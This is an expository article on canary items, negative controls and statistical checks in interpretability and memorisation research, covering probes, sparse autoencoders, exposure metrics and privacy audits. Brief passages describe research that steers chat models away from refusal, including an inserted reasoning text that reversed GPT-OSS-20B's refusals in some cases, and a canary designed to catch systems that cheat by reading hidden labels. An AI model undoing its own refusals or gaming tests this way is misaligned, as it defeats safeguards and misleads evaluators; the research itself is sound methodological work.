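# Canary checks and negative controls in language-model interpretability experiments

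## What a canary and a negative control each test

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its output by examining the computation inside it. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes, every layer computes activations, which are long vectors of numbers. Researchers look for structure in these activations and then make a claim about the model, for example that one part of it tracks whether a request is harmful. Such an experiment can miss a real effect, which researchers test for with canary items that contain a planted effect. It can also report an effect that isn't there, which they test for with negative controls that contain no effect.

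Most of these experiments use a few tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the tense of a sentence, from the model's activations. Probes and many other methods work with directions, which are vectors in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept or use to change the model's behaviour. Ablation means removing or replacing part of the activations to see how the output changes. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one matches a concept a person could name.

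### Why there is no answer key

Nobody designs the mechanism inside a trained language model, and training produces no description of it. A researcher who extracts a circuit or a feature therefore has nothing to compare it with. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies of how small networks learn operations on mathematical groups, which reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper established that both were partly right, and that differences in experimental method had made the two studies impossible to compare.

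Disputes of this sort are hard to settle because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues, many interpretability questions are non-identifiable, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the measurements equally well. One cause is redundancy in large networks, which can contain several pathways that each produce a behaviour on their own. Removing one may therefore change nothing, and quite different circuits may pass the same test. The paper also collects cases in which probes, SAEs and circuit searches returned plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain scan in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people.

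Plausibility is poor evidence, so a researcher can test her method by running it on cases whose answer she already knows. OHDSI's *Chapter 18 Method Validity*, part of a handbook for research on health records, calls such cases "control hypotheses" and divides them into positive and negative ones. They show whether the method responds to what it is supposed to measure and to nothing else. They do not remove non-identifiability, since two incompatible circuits can both pass.

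### The terms and their origin

A positive control is a condition in which the experimenter knows the effect is present. A canary item is a kind of positive control that is planted with a known effect and run through the same pipeline as the real items. If the pipeline works, it must detect the canary. A negative control is a condition in which the effect should be absent. Before the run, the experimenter writes down an expectation for each control, which is the result it should give, including a threshold. The observed results across many controls give the method's sensitivity, which is the share of real effects it detects, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of no-effect cases in which it reports an effect.

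Laboratory biologists routinely use both kinds of control. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, describe a screen for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer. The screen also includes an antibiotic that is certain to prevent all biofilm, and a condition with no compound, in which biofilm should grow freely. If biofilm appears with the antibiotic, or doesn't appear when no compound is added, the readings for the candidate compounds may be worthless.

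Hunter and colleagues also define the two kinds of control formally. Let Y(w) be the outcome that a unit (a plate, a patient) would show under treatment w. A null control is a treatment for which the experimenter assumes Y(w) = 0, and a non-null control is one for which she assumes Y(w) ≠ 0. They prefer these names to the older ones for two reasons. Some studies use "negative control" for a group that receives no intervention, while others use it for a group that receives the standard treatment, and a "positive" control can have an effect below zero.

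Epidemiologists, who often cannot run experiments, borrowed the idea of negative controls from the laboratory. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, proposed using them to detect confounding and bias in observational studies. In research on air pollution and mortality, for example, pollution on the day after a death cannot have caused it. If the analysis still links the two, something other than a causal effect is producing associations, and the main finding becomes doubtful too.

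Interpretability researchers have one advantage over epidemiologists in that they can build their controls. They can give the network random weights to produce a null model (a version with the mechanism of interest destroyed), shuffle the labels used to train a probe, or run a sham trial, which is identical to an intervention trial except that nothing is changed. Several such controls need no more computation than a single pass of text through the network, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, so computation is rarely a good reason to leave them out.

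### Three uses of the word "canary"

"Canary" has two other established meanings in machine learning. In privacy research, a canary is a secret that auditors plant in training data or other sensitive data to test whether the model reveals it. *ContextLeak* (2025) uses the term this way. In benchmarking, a canary string is a unique run of characters that the makers of a test put in its files so that model developers can recognise those files and leave them out of the training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced such a string in 2022. The string keeps files out of training data only if developers filter for it.

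In interpretability experiments, the relevant kind of canary is an item with a known answer, used to test a pipeline. Its closest equivalent outside computing may be the attention check in surveys, a question about a detail of the text that anyone who has read the text will answer correctly. The expected result on a canary can be a pass or a failure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) discusses an "impossible-case" canary, an item whose official answer is deliberately wrong. A system that reasons normally should fail it, and a pass is a reason to check whether the system had access to the hidden labels. By the definitions above, that item is a negative control. The paper sensibly cautions that a pass does not prove cheating, because coincidence or an unrelated bug can also produce one.

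Interpretability papers mostly use the older laboratory term "positive control" for an item that the method should detect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) runs a "positive control" on a test of SAE features. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) recommends a "positive-control ladder", a scale from a floor, through random directions, to directions with a known effect.

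### The four possible outcomes

An experiment that includes both checks can end in four ways.

| Canary | Negative control | What the outcome reveals | What follows for the main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Silent | The pipeline works, at least for effects as strong as the planted one | A positive result is evidence for the effect. A negative result is evidence against effects of that strength |
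| Missed | Silent | A broken hook (the code that reads or changes activations), the wrong layer or token position, or a test too weak to find anything | A negative result is no evidence of absence. A positive result is suspect until someone explains the miss |
| Found | Not silent | Leakage of the answer into the test, a biased scorer, or a search through many candidates without statistical correction | A positive result may be an artefact. Only the margin over the controls can count |
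| Missed | Not silent | A score unrelated to the effect | Neither a positive nor a negative result is informative, and the measurement needs replacing |

The qualification about strength in the top row matters because a canary much stronger than the effect in question shows only that the equipment works. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion in audio that included physiological recordings, reports a null result for individual participants, although all its positive controls passed. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any effect of plausible size.

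In Reblitz-Richardson's work on how chat models refuse harmful requests, one of the misses came from testing at the wrong layer. One intervention swapped activations to remove the harmful content from a request. In a Llama model, this pushed the model away from refusal at layers 8, 12 and 14, with effects between −0.11 and −0.20. At layer 16, where the model's answer was already determined, the effect was −0.014 and no longer coherent. A comparison made only at layer 16 suggested that Llama's refusals were a one-way latch that a second model, OLMo, did not have. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the comparison at layer 12, the difference between the two models shrank from 1.03 to 0.26 and no longer supported that finding.

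Another experiment from the same programme belongs in the bottom row of the table. It tested whether the direction that governs refusal lies inside a three-dimensional subspace built from directions for moral content. The score was, roughly, the share of a direction's length that falls within the subspace. As positive controls, Reblitz-Richardson used moral directions that had not been used to build the subspace. These scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the threshold of 0.557, which was the 95th percentile for random directions with the same covariance as the activations.

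This happened because the activations at that token position effectively occupy few dimensions. The participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², estimates that number, where the λ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix (the variances along its principal axes). At this token it was 14.7, although the activation vectors have thousands of entries. In a space of 14.7 dimensions, a random direction has about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 of its length in any three-dimensional subspace by chance. A threshold low enough for the positive controls to pass would therefore also pass roughly half of the random directions, so no threshold could have made the test work. A low score for the refusal direction would have seemed to show that refusal is separate from moral content, but it would not have supported that conclusion.

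On Qwen2.5-7B the same kind of score failed for a different reason. A single dimension carried 59% of the variance, and nearly every random direction was partly aligned with it. The 95th percentile for random directions rose to 0.92 out of a possible 1, so hardly any direction could have scored clearly higher. Rescaling each dimension by its own spread fixed most of the problem. All these cases come from one author's research programme, most of them from one or two models, and the note includes only the failures that somebody caught. They show that such errors happen and look like findings, but they can't be used to estimate how often the errors occur.

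Testing many hypotheses without correcting for the number tested is the most familiar way to end up in the row with a working canary and a noisy control. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) gives a rare full count, for models of biological data rather than text. Of 141 hypotheses about structure inside the models, 40 gave a result that at least pointed in the right direction. Roughly 27 of those held up against the main null control, and fewer than 15 held up against a stricter one. If the paper had reported only the 40, most of its reported findings would have failed the stricter control.

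All four rows assume that the controls are valid, which also needs checking. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* planted its effect by ablating, for each feature, the direction that should matter most for predicting the word the feature stands for. The ablation should hurt the prediction of that word more than other predictions. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, it never had the wrong effect, meaning that it never hurt other predictions more. The test being evaluated then detected the planted effect in 79% of cases at layer 4 and in all cases at layer 8. In the larger Pythia-410m, at layer 8, the ablation had the wrong effect 93% of the time. The 7% detection rate at that site is therefore not evidence about the test, because the planted effect was mostly missing. The paper uses the control only where the wrong-effect rate is under 10%, which left the two Pythia-160m sites.

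Negative controls can mislead too. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out that a clean one is sometimes impossible to build, because whatever removes the effect also changes the surface features that the judgement relies on. A carelessly built control can contain cues from the real condition, which cause false alarms. Missed alarms are harder to notice, and *Negative controls*, an epidemiological article on concepts and caveats, observes that they can occur when two opposing biases cancel.

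### How rare effects and small samples change the reading

A false-positive rate of 5% is often acceptable for a single hypothesis, but it can make most findings false when a method searches through thousands of candidates at once, as interpretability methods tend to do. Suppose an SAE yields 10,000 candidate features, 1% of which have the property a researcher is looking for, and the test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The test would correctly flag 90 of the 100 features that have the property and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 that don't, so only about 15% of the 585 findings would be real.

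In general, with a share π of real effects, sensitivity s and false-positive rate α, the share of findings that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)α).

In this example, perfect sensitivity raises the share of findings that are real only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 instead raises it to 48%, and cutting it to 0.001 raises it to 90%. If the test finds only 20 of the 100 real features and the false-positive rate stays at 0.05, fewer than 4% of the findings are real. This is one reason to doubt a test's positive results, as well as its negative ones, when it misses a canary.

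The false-positive rate is thus the number to know, and negative controls are the way to estimate it. A handful of silent controls says little about it. If the true rate is p and the controls are independent, the chance that all n of them stay silent is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 100 controls and no false alarms, the bound is about 3%. With 16 it is 17%, so a method that passes all 16 could still raise a false alarm in one case out of six. In the example with 10,000 features, the false-positive rate must be about 0.9% or lower for half of the findings to be real, and supporting that claim takes about 330 controls in a row without a false alarm. By the same arithmetic, a method that finds ten out of ten canaries may have a true sensitivity of only 74%.

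Reblitz-Richardson reports a zero of this kind. A text placed at the start of the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was meant to stop the model from refusing. It succeeded in none of seven cases, and the computed confidence interval had a width of zero, as if the result were exact. The common shortcut of dividing three by n puts the upper bound at 43%, and the exact formula puts it at 35%. In a later run with a graded series of such texts, the strongest ones reversed the refusal in six of ten cases, which is above both bounds. The bounds account only for chance variation under fixed conditions, and the first run had used a weaker text on requests that the model was strongly disposed to refuse.

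### Why the expectation comes before the run

A control protects against error only if it can fail, and a researcher can keep it from failing in many ways after the run. She can see a canary score of 0.3 and decide that 0.25 was a fair threshold, drop a noisy control as badly built, or declare a surprising alarm a real effect. Each decision may be correct, but nobody can tell whether she would have made it if the result had gone the other way. For the same reason, the epidemiological guidance paper *Negative controls and how to use them* recommends that researchers define the sources of bias and its expected direction in advance.

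*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) tested whether the format of a written theory affects the program that a language model builds from it, and registered its controls and thresholds beforehand. One threshold required a directional effect to exceed a direction-free baseline by at least 0.15. None of the four comparisons met this threshold, although one met the registered criterion for statistical significance. Without the registered threshold, the paper could easily have presented that comparison as its main finding.

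An expectation fixed in advance can also be wrong. When Reblitz-Richardson split the signal for refusal in OLMo into the contributions of single components, the contributions should have added up to the true total, a ratio of 1. The calculation skipped a normalisation step peculiar to this architecture, which produced a ratio of 3.05, but the run passed because the rule on record only required at least 0.90. Restoring the step brought the ratio to 0.9999. The written rule was definite enough to correct, and it now also has an upper limit of 1.10.

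Lan and colleagues discuss in their position paper whether the field should share such rules. They call for a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticism at any time, guidelines developed from those discussions, and tools that trace each claim to the evidence and assumptions it depends on. Several of their sample guidelines amount to canaries and negative controls. If a network with a known mechanism exists, a method should recover that mechanism before researchers apply the method to an opaque model. An explanation that survives when the labels or weights are randomised "fails a minimum bar". They also ask for preregistered tests and checks that no test material has leaked into training or tuning. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability can be used to evaluate models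 only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

One objection is that the field is too young for standards, and that a checklist would reward studies for ticking boxes. Lan and colleagues answer that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that meeting them is only one of many signs of quality. This answer is reasonable but untested. The platform has no users yet, and the sample guidelines mostly don't specify how many controls a study needs or how strong a planted effect should be.

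## Canary sequences planted in training data

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the privacy canary, a random secret planted in training text to measure whether a model memorises it. The test is much like a positive control, except that the researcher knows the secret was in the training text but not whether the model memorised it. A low reading can therefore mean that the model did not memorise the canary, or that it did and the measurement missed it.

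### Exposure

Carlini and colleagues begin with a fixed format, such as "The random number is" followed by blanks for nine digits, and fill the blanks at random to make the canary. After training, they compute the model's loss on the canary and on every other way of filling the blanks. The loss is the log-perplexity, the sum of −log₂ p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the previous ones. The canary's rank is its position when all candidates are sorted from lowest to highest loss.

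In one experiment, researchers planted the number 281265017 in five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network of about 600,000 parameters on the text. The canary had the lowest log-perplexity of a billion candidates, at 14.63. The next lowest, at 18.56, differed from the canary by a single digit, and the model gave it about a fifteenth of the canary's probability.

Exposure turns the rank into bits:

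exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank).

A six-digit secret has a million possible values, so a canary at rank 1 has the maximum exposure of log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9 bits. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 10 bits, at rank 500,000 it is 1 bit, and in last place it is 0. Exposure falls by 3.3 bits each time the rank number increases tenfold.

The candidates that nobody inserted serve as a negative control. Because the experimenter draws the canary at random, a canary that never entered the training text is equally likely to land at any rank, however the model scores the candidates. Its chance of reaching an exposure of k bits or more is 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a thousand for 10 bits. Its median exposure is 1 bit and its mean is about 1.4 bits. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies the measure to models that predict people's movements, describes an exposure of 0 as the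 sign of no memorisation, which sets the baseline slightly too low.

A canary can have a rank of 1 even if the model would not write it unprompted. In the nine-digit experiment, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the canary began with 2. Exposure can thus reveal memorisation that a test based on generated text would miss. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure for this purpose in a study of fine-tuning, and also compares its models with one fine-tuned without canaries to measure how the insertions affect task performance.

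Researchers can also insert different canaries different numbers of times to find out how much repetition the test needs to detect memorisation. In a small English–Vietnamese translation model, Carlini and colleagues found that one insertion gave an exposure of about 10 bits and four were enough for complete memorisation. In Smart Compose, Google's text-completion model for email, exposure reached only 10 after 10,000 insertions among a billion training sequences, and there was no sign that the model memorised very rare canaries.

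Some exposures are estimates because there are too many candidates to rank. For a canary of eight words from a vocabulary of 267,735, the maximum exposure is 144 bits, and nobody can compute the loss of 2¹⁴⁴ candidates. Carlini and colleagues compute the loss for a sample, fit a skew-normal curve to it, and use the curve to estimate the share of candidates that should have a lower loss than the canary. In the nine-digit experiment, a goodness-of-fit test on a million samples did not reject the curve. But a million samples provide almost no information about events much rarer than one in a million, so very high estimates depend on the assumed shape of the curve's tail.

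### Calibration by an unexposed model

A model trained on ordinary text gives common numbers such as 123456 a higher probability than numbers such as 418463, whether or not either was a canary. If an experimenter picked 123456 by hand as the canary, it would rank high even if the model had not memorised it. Choosing canaries at random makes this rare, but common numbers still rank near the top and push a memorised canary down the list.

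In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) trained small versions of GPT-2 on about three million tokens of Wikipedia text containing six-digit canaries. They averaged the exposure over 2,025 combinations of canary and preceding text. Ranking by the model's loss alone gave an average exposure of 3.1 bits, which is less than one digit of the secret and only 1.7 bits above the average for canaries that were never inserted.

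They then trained further models on random subsets of the same text without any canaries. For a candidate number c after the preceding text p, the calibrated score is

log f(p + c) − (1/N) Σ log gᵢ(p + c),

where f is the probability under the model being tested and g₁ to g_N are the probabilities under the N unexposed models. Suppose the tested model gives 123456 a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the canary 418463 a probability of 1 in 100,000, while the unexposed models give them 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. On loss alone, 123456 ranks higher. After calibration it scores 0 and the canary scores 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), so the order is reversed.

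Calibrating the test against two models that had not been exposed to the canaries raised the average exposure from 3.1 to 7.1 bits, which cuts the number of guesses needed by a factor of 16. Adding more such models raised it only to 7.4. The share of canaries that Tramèr and colleagues could recover within 100 guesses rose from 0.1% to 10%. The canaries and the tested models did not change, so most of what the uncalibrated test had missed was already present in the models. The negative control made the test more sensitive here, which is not its usual purpose.

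### Canaries that are hard to memorise

A poorly chosen canary can also mislead. Developers who plant random canaries in large models' training data tend to report little memorisation, while researchers who attack such models extract a good deal of training text. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, attribute the gap to the data each group looks at. The attackers find whatever is easiest to extract, but a model does not necessarily memorise random strings most readily, so an audit that relies on them will underestimate leakage.

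Their canaries consist of an ordinary piece of text followed by a secret, usually a single token, and they compared five ways of choosing it:

- a random token
- a token that is rare in the training data ("unigram")
- a pair of tokens that seldom follow each other ("bigram")
- the token that the model itself considers least likely at that point ("model-based")
- a token newly added to the vocabulary, which occurs nowhere else in the data ("new")

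After fine-tuning, Panda and colleagues used the model's loss on each canary to classify it as present in or absent from the training data. The present and absent canaries came from the same distribution, whereas many earlier tests of this kind succeeded by detecting some other difference between the two groups, such as topic or date. They report the test's sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 1%. Some of their results on PersonaChat, a set of conversations, follow.

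| Model | Random | Bigram | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 1.2% | 4.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.2% | 19.2% | 49.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.8% | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 52.4% | 28.2% |

An auditor using random canaries on Pythia-160m would have detected members at almost exactly the false-alarm rate, and might have concluded that the model memorised nothing. The new-token canaries showed that it had memorised some of them. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, new-token canaries did worse than random ones. The unigram and bigram canaries beat the random ones on all ten models.

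These figures come from runs in which the model was trained to predict only the secret. When it was also trained to predict the preceding text, as in pretraining, sensitivity fell to 0.4–3.6% for random canaries and 0.8–28.2% for new tokens.

Panda and colleagues also audited models trained with differential privacy, a method that adds noise to training and gives a mathematical limit on leakage. Its parameter ε means that including any one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small failure probability. The theory guaranteed an ε of at most 4 for these models. An audit gives a lower bound on ε, based on what the auditor detects. Averaged over four training set-ups for GPT-2, the lower bound at 95% confidence was 0.97 with new tokens and 0.09 with random tokens. The procedure could not have produced a bound of 4 with any canary, since 100 guesses,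 all correct, would have given only 2.99 at 99% confidence. We therefore cannot tell from the gap between the measured bounds and 4 how much leakage the audit missed.

These canaries overstate the ordinary risk, because real private data never contains a token invented for the purpose. But an auditor who wants to know the worst case needs the canary that is easiest to memorise. Carlini and colleagues had already recommended strings very unlike the training data for worst-case estimates and more typical strings for average ones. The biggest model in this comparison had about three billion parameters, so the claim that published audits of the largest models underestimate leakage is still an inference.

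### The same canaries, different verdicts

Even with a well-chosen canary, the verdict can depend on which tokens the researcher measures. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that processes text and images. They trained one version on 20 text canaries and another on 20 image canaries until each could reproduce all of its canaries. They stopped training the third before it could reproduce any of its 20 image canaries. They then fine-tuned each version on data without canary strings and measured whether this damaged or revived its memory of the canaries.

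Each text canary is a string of 16 hexadecimal characters between the markers "TEXTCAN-" and "-END". When the model's tokeniser splits the full answer, positions 0 to 9 hold a preamble, position 10 holds the opening marker, positions 11 to 23 hold the secret characters, and position 24 holds the closing marker. The main measurement was the average loss over positions 0 to 19. This window includes 11 tokens that are not secret and only the first nine of the 13 secret tokens.

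Fan and colleagues compared this average with the average loss over all 13 secret tokens and with exact recall, the share of canaries that the model reproduces when it always picks the most probable next token. The measurements gave conflicting results in three conditions. A positive change means a higher loss and so weaker memorization.

| Canaries and fine-tuning data | Change over first 20 tokens | Change over whole secret | Exact recall afterwards | Verdict of the 20-token window |
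|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text canaries, screenshot tasks | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 88% (from 100%) | Missed the damage |
| Text canaries, refusals of harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100% | False alarm |
| Briefly trained image canaries, screenshot tasks | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0% | Unclear |

The damage in the first condition was at position 23, the last token of the secret, where the loss rose to 0.119, about 450 times the baseline. The loss at all earlier positions stayed flat. Only three of the 20 canaries accounted for all seven failures in 60 attempts, and in each failure the model got only the last one or two characters wrong. When the researchers allowed 16 attempts with some randomness, the model produced the correct string in 58 of the 60 cases, so it had not lost the secret.

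In the second condition, about 99% of the change came from the preamble, the standard wording before the secret. Fine-tuning made the model assign a lower probability to that wording but barely changed the probability it assigned to the secret.

The third condition is harder to interpret. The loss fell on the secret tokens inside the window and rose on those outside it, by about 0.06 per token. The model could have learned part of the secrets, or only become better at predicting hexadecimal strings in this format. Decoys, such as the same characters in shuffled order or a secret from another canary, could distinguish these explanations, because a model that had learned only the format would improve on them too. Fan and colleagues did not test decoys in this condition.

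They repeated each condition with three random seeds, using the same 20 canaries each time, which gives 60 pairs of canary and seed. They then computed two kinds of 95% interval, one applying Student's t to the three seed averages and the other using a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the seeds and then the canaries within each seed, 10,000 times. In the first condition, both intervals for the whole secret lie above zero (0.0066 to 0.0200 for t and 0.0061 to 0.0226 for the bootstrap). In the third, the t interval is still above zero (0.0027 to 0.0124), but the bootstrap interval includes it (−0.0045 to 0.0198). The wider bootstrap interval is safer to rely on because the t interval reflects only the differences between seeds and leaves out how much the result depends on those 20 canaries.

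The researchers also chose the three conditions from 34 after seeing the results, because the measurements disagreed there. They acknowledge that the intervals therefore describe only these cases and don't support wider inference. Across all 34 conditions, the 20-token average and the whole-secret loss had a correlation of 0.82, so the two usually agreed. In two smaller models, none of the three mechanisms recurred in the corresponding conditions, although one of the models showed a different disagreement between the measurements.

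Two controls help to interpret the first two failures. As a positive control, the researchers repeated the screenshot fine-tuning with the canaries added to the data. The change over the whole secret shrank from +0.0133 to +0.0006 and exact recall returned to 100%, while the 20-token average stayed flat, as it had before. As a negative control, they replaced the fine-tuning with random noise of matched size, which moved the 20-token average by no more than 0.00001 in the two fully trained versions. This control could not reveal the false alarm that the same measurement gave after fine-tuning on refusals, because random noise does not shift the preamble in the systematic way that fine-tuning can.

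Fan and colleagues recommend reporting the loss over the whole secret, a breakdown by part of the answer, exact recall over at least four attempts, and decoys. The breakdown takes little work and would have revealed both clear failures.

### Information written into known weights

All these tests detect whether a model has memorised something. Localisation methods try to identify the neurons or weights that store it. Planting a canary in the training text does not give researchers a known location to check those methods against, because training can store the canary anywhere in the model.

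In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) write a new piece of information into a small, chosen subset of a model's weights, which is a more direct intervention than fine-tuning the whole model to have a hidden behaviour. Their INJ benchmark then scores each localisation method by how well the weights it selects match that subset. They ran the test on two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters.

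A second benchmark, DEL, uses sequences that the models memorised during pretraining, for which no true location is known. Chang and colleagues switch off the neurons a method identifies and measure how far this deletes the sequence. To check specificity, they also test whether other memories stay intact. According to the summary in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods could find neurons that contribute to memorisation, but switching them off often damaged other memorised sequences.

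Success on INJ shows that a method can find information confined to a few weights. It doesn't show that pretraining confines information in this way, and the side effects in DEL suggest that many memorised sequences share neurons. If a method fails on INJ, where a compact location certainly exists, there is little reason to trust it when it reports one in an ordinary model.

### Many experiments in one training run

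Planting data during pretraining takes a lot of compute because each experiment normally needs its own model. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) combined ten experiments in a single training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8% of the data, and compared the result with the original model. The two models scored 55.15% and 55.51% on 10,000 benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments, so the planted data had little effect on general performance.

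When experiments share a training run, one may alter the result of another. As a first check, Bordt and Pawelczyk designed five of the ten experiments to replicate known results. In one, rare-token canaries were the easiest to detect, followed by model-based and then random canaries, the same order that Panda and colleagues had found. Another confirmed that a model can complete texts word for word even if they never appeared verbatim in its training data, which it did for 74.4% of the test sequences. The other three, on leaked benchmark questions, poisoned data and forgetting, also agreed with earlier work.

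These replications reproduce the general finding, but the exact figures could differ. For example, the model overfitted less to leaked benchmark questions than the models in the original study did. Agreement on the general finding would not reveal interference that changed only the size of an effect.

For that reason, Bordt and Pawelczyk also tested directly for interference. They define experiments as independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution whichever of the others are present. Checking this fully for ten experiments would require 1,024 training runs, one for every combination. Instead, they continued training a partly trained checkpoint for a few steps, with about 1% of the data replaced by the material of one experiment, and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment in turn, then inserted all the material together.

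Null results could mean either that the planted experiments don't interfere with each other or that a few steps of training are too few to show interference. As a positive control, the researchers ran the same test on benchmarks that earlier work had suggested were related. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points, and other pairs of benchmarks also affected each other. The effects of the planted experiments on one another were all small and statistically insignificant.

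The test does not suit the verbatim completion experiment, so the evidence of independence does not extend to that experiment. The positive control also involved a strong dependence, since the two ARC sets contain similar questions. The control shows that the test can detect a dependence of several points, but it does not establish the smallest interference the test can detect.

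## Probes tested on scrambled labels and untrained networks

When a probe predicts a property from a network's activations with high accuracy, researchers often conclude that the network represents the property. But high accuracy can have two other causes. The probe may have learned the task from its labelled training examples, using the activations only to identify each word. Or the input alone may be enough to predict the property. For example, "the" is almost always a determiner, so a probe could label it correctly even if the network only passed the word along. Researchers scramble the labels to measure how much a probe can learn by itself, and test probes on untrained networks to measure how much can be predicted from the input.

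### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a negative control from labels that no network could have learned. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random label from 1 to 45, and every occurrence of the word kept that label. The random labels had roughly the same frequencies as the real tags. In their example, the labels for "The cat ran quickly." are 10, 37, 10, 15 and 3, where the 3 is for the full stop. "The" and "ran" also have the label 10 in "The dog ran after!"

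Grammar and meaning do not help to predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. It can only guess the labels of words absent from its training data. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A highly selective probe does well on the real task but is poor at memorising arbitrary labels.

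They trained probes on activations from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, using 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English text. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each tag. A multilayer probe first passes the activations through one or two hidden layers of its own.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
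|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

The six probes are within 0.3 percentage points of each other on the real tags but differ by up to 29 points on the random labels. The one-layer probe with 1,000 units scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 points on the random one. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were common at the time, are larger than this task needs. But even the ordinary linear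 probe got 71% of the random labels right, so simplicity alone does not rule out memorisation.

Training on fewer examples or penalising large weights also raised selectivity at some settings. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity. At a dropout rate of 0.4, the selectivity of the larger two-layer probe fell from 4.2 to 3.4.

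The second task in the study gives a reason not to always choose the smallest probe. For each word, the probe had to find the word it depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word type always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. After Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, a two-layer probe still scored 92.8% on the real task, against 91.0% for a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words). They infer that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. The bilinear probe was more selective, at 7.9 against 3.0, so a researcher who chose a probe by selectivity alone would have missed that information.

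Hewitt and Liang also found that the multilayer part-of-speech probe often labelled singular names ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." The linear probe did this much less. They suspect that the multilayer probe combined a signal for proper names with a misleading signal for plurals. If so, some of its output reflected distinctions that the probe itself had constructed.

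### What an untrained network already gives

In the same study, Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors into a network with random weights and probed the network's output for parts of speech. The word vectors carry no information about context, and the network had not learned to use context.

| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | One-layer probe: accuracy | One-layer probe: selectivity |
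|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

The one-layer probe scored 97.1% on the untrained network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone could not show whether the second layer had added anything about parts of speech. In the control task, probes could memorise random labels much more easily from the untrained network, which suggests that they relied on word identity there. Because word identity is harder to read from ELMo's second layer, Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe must have used something the model had computed to score almost as well.

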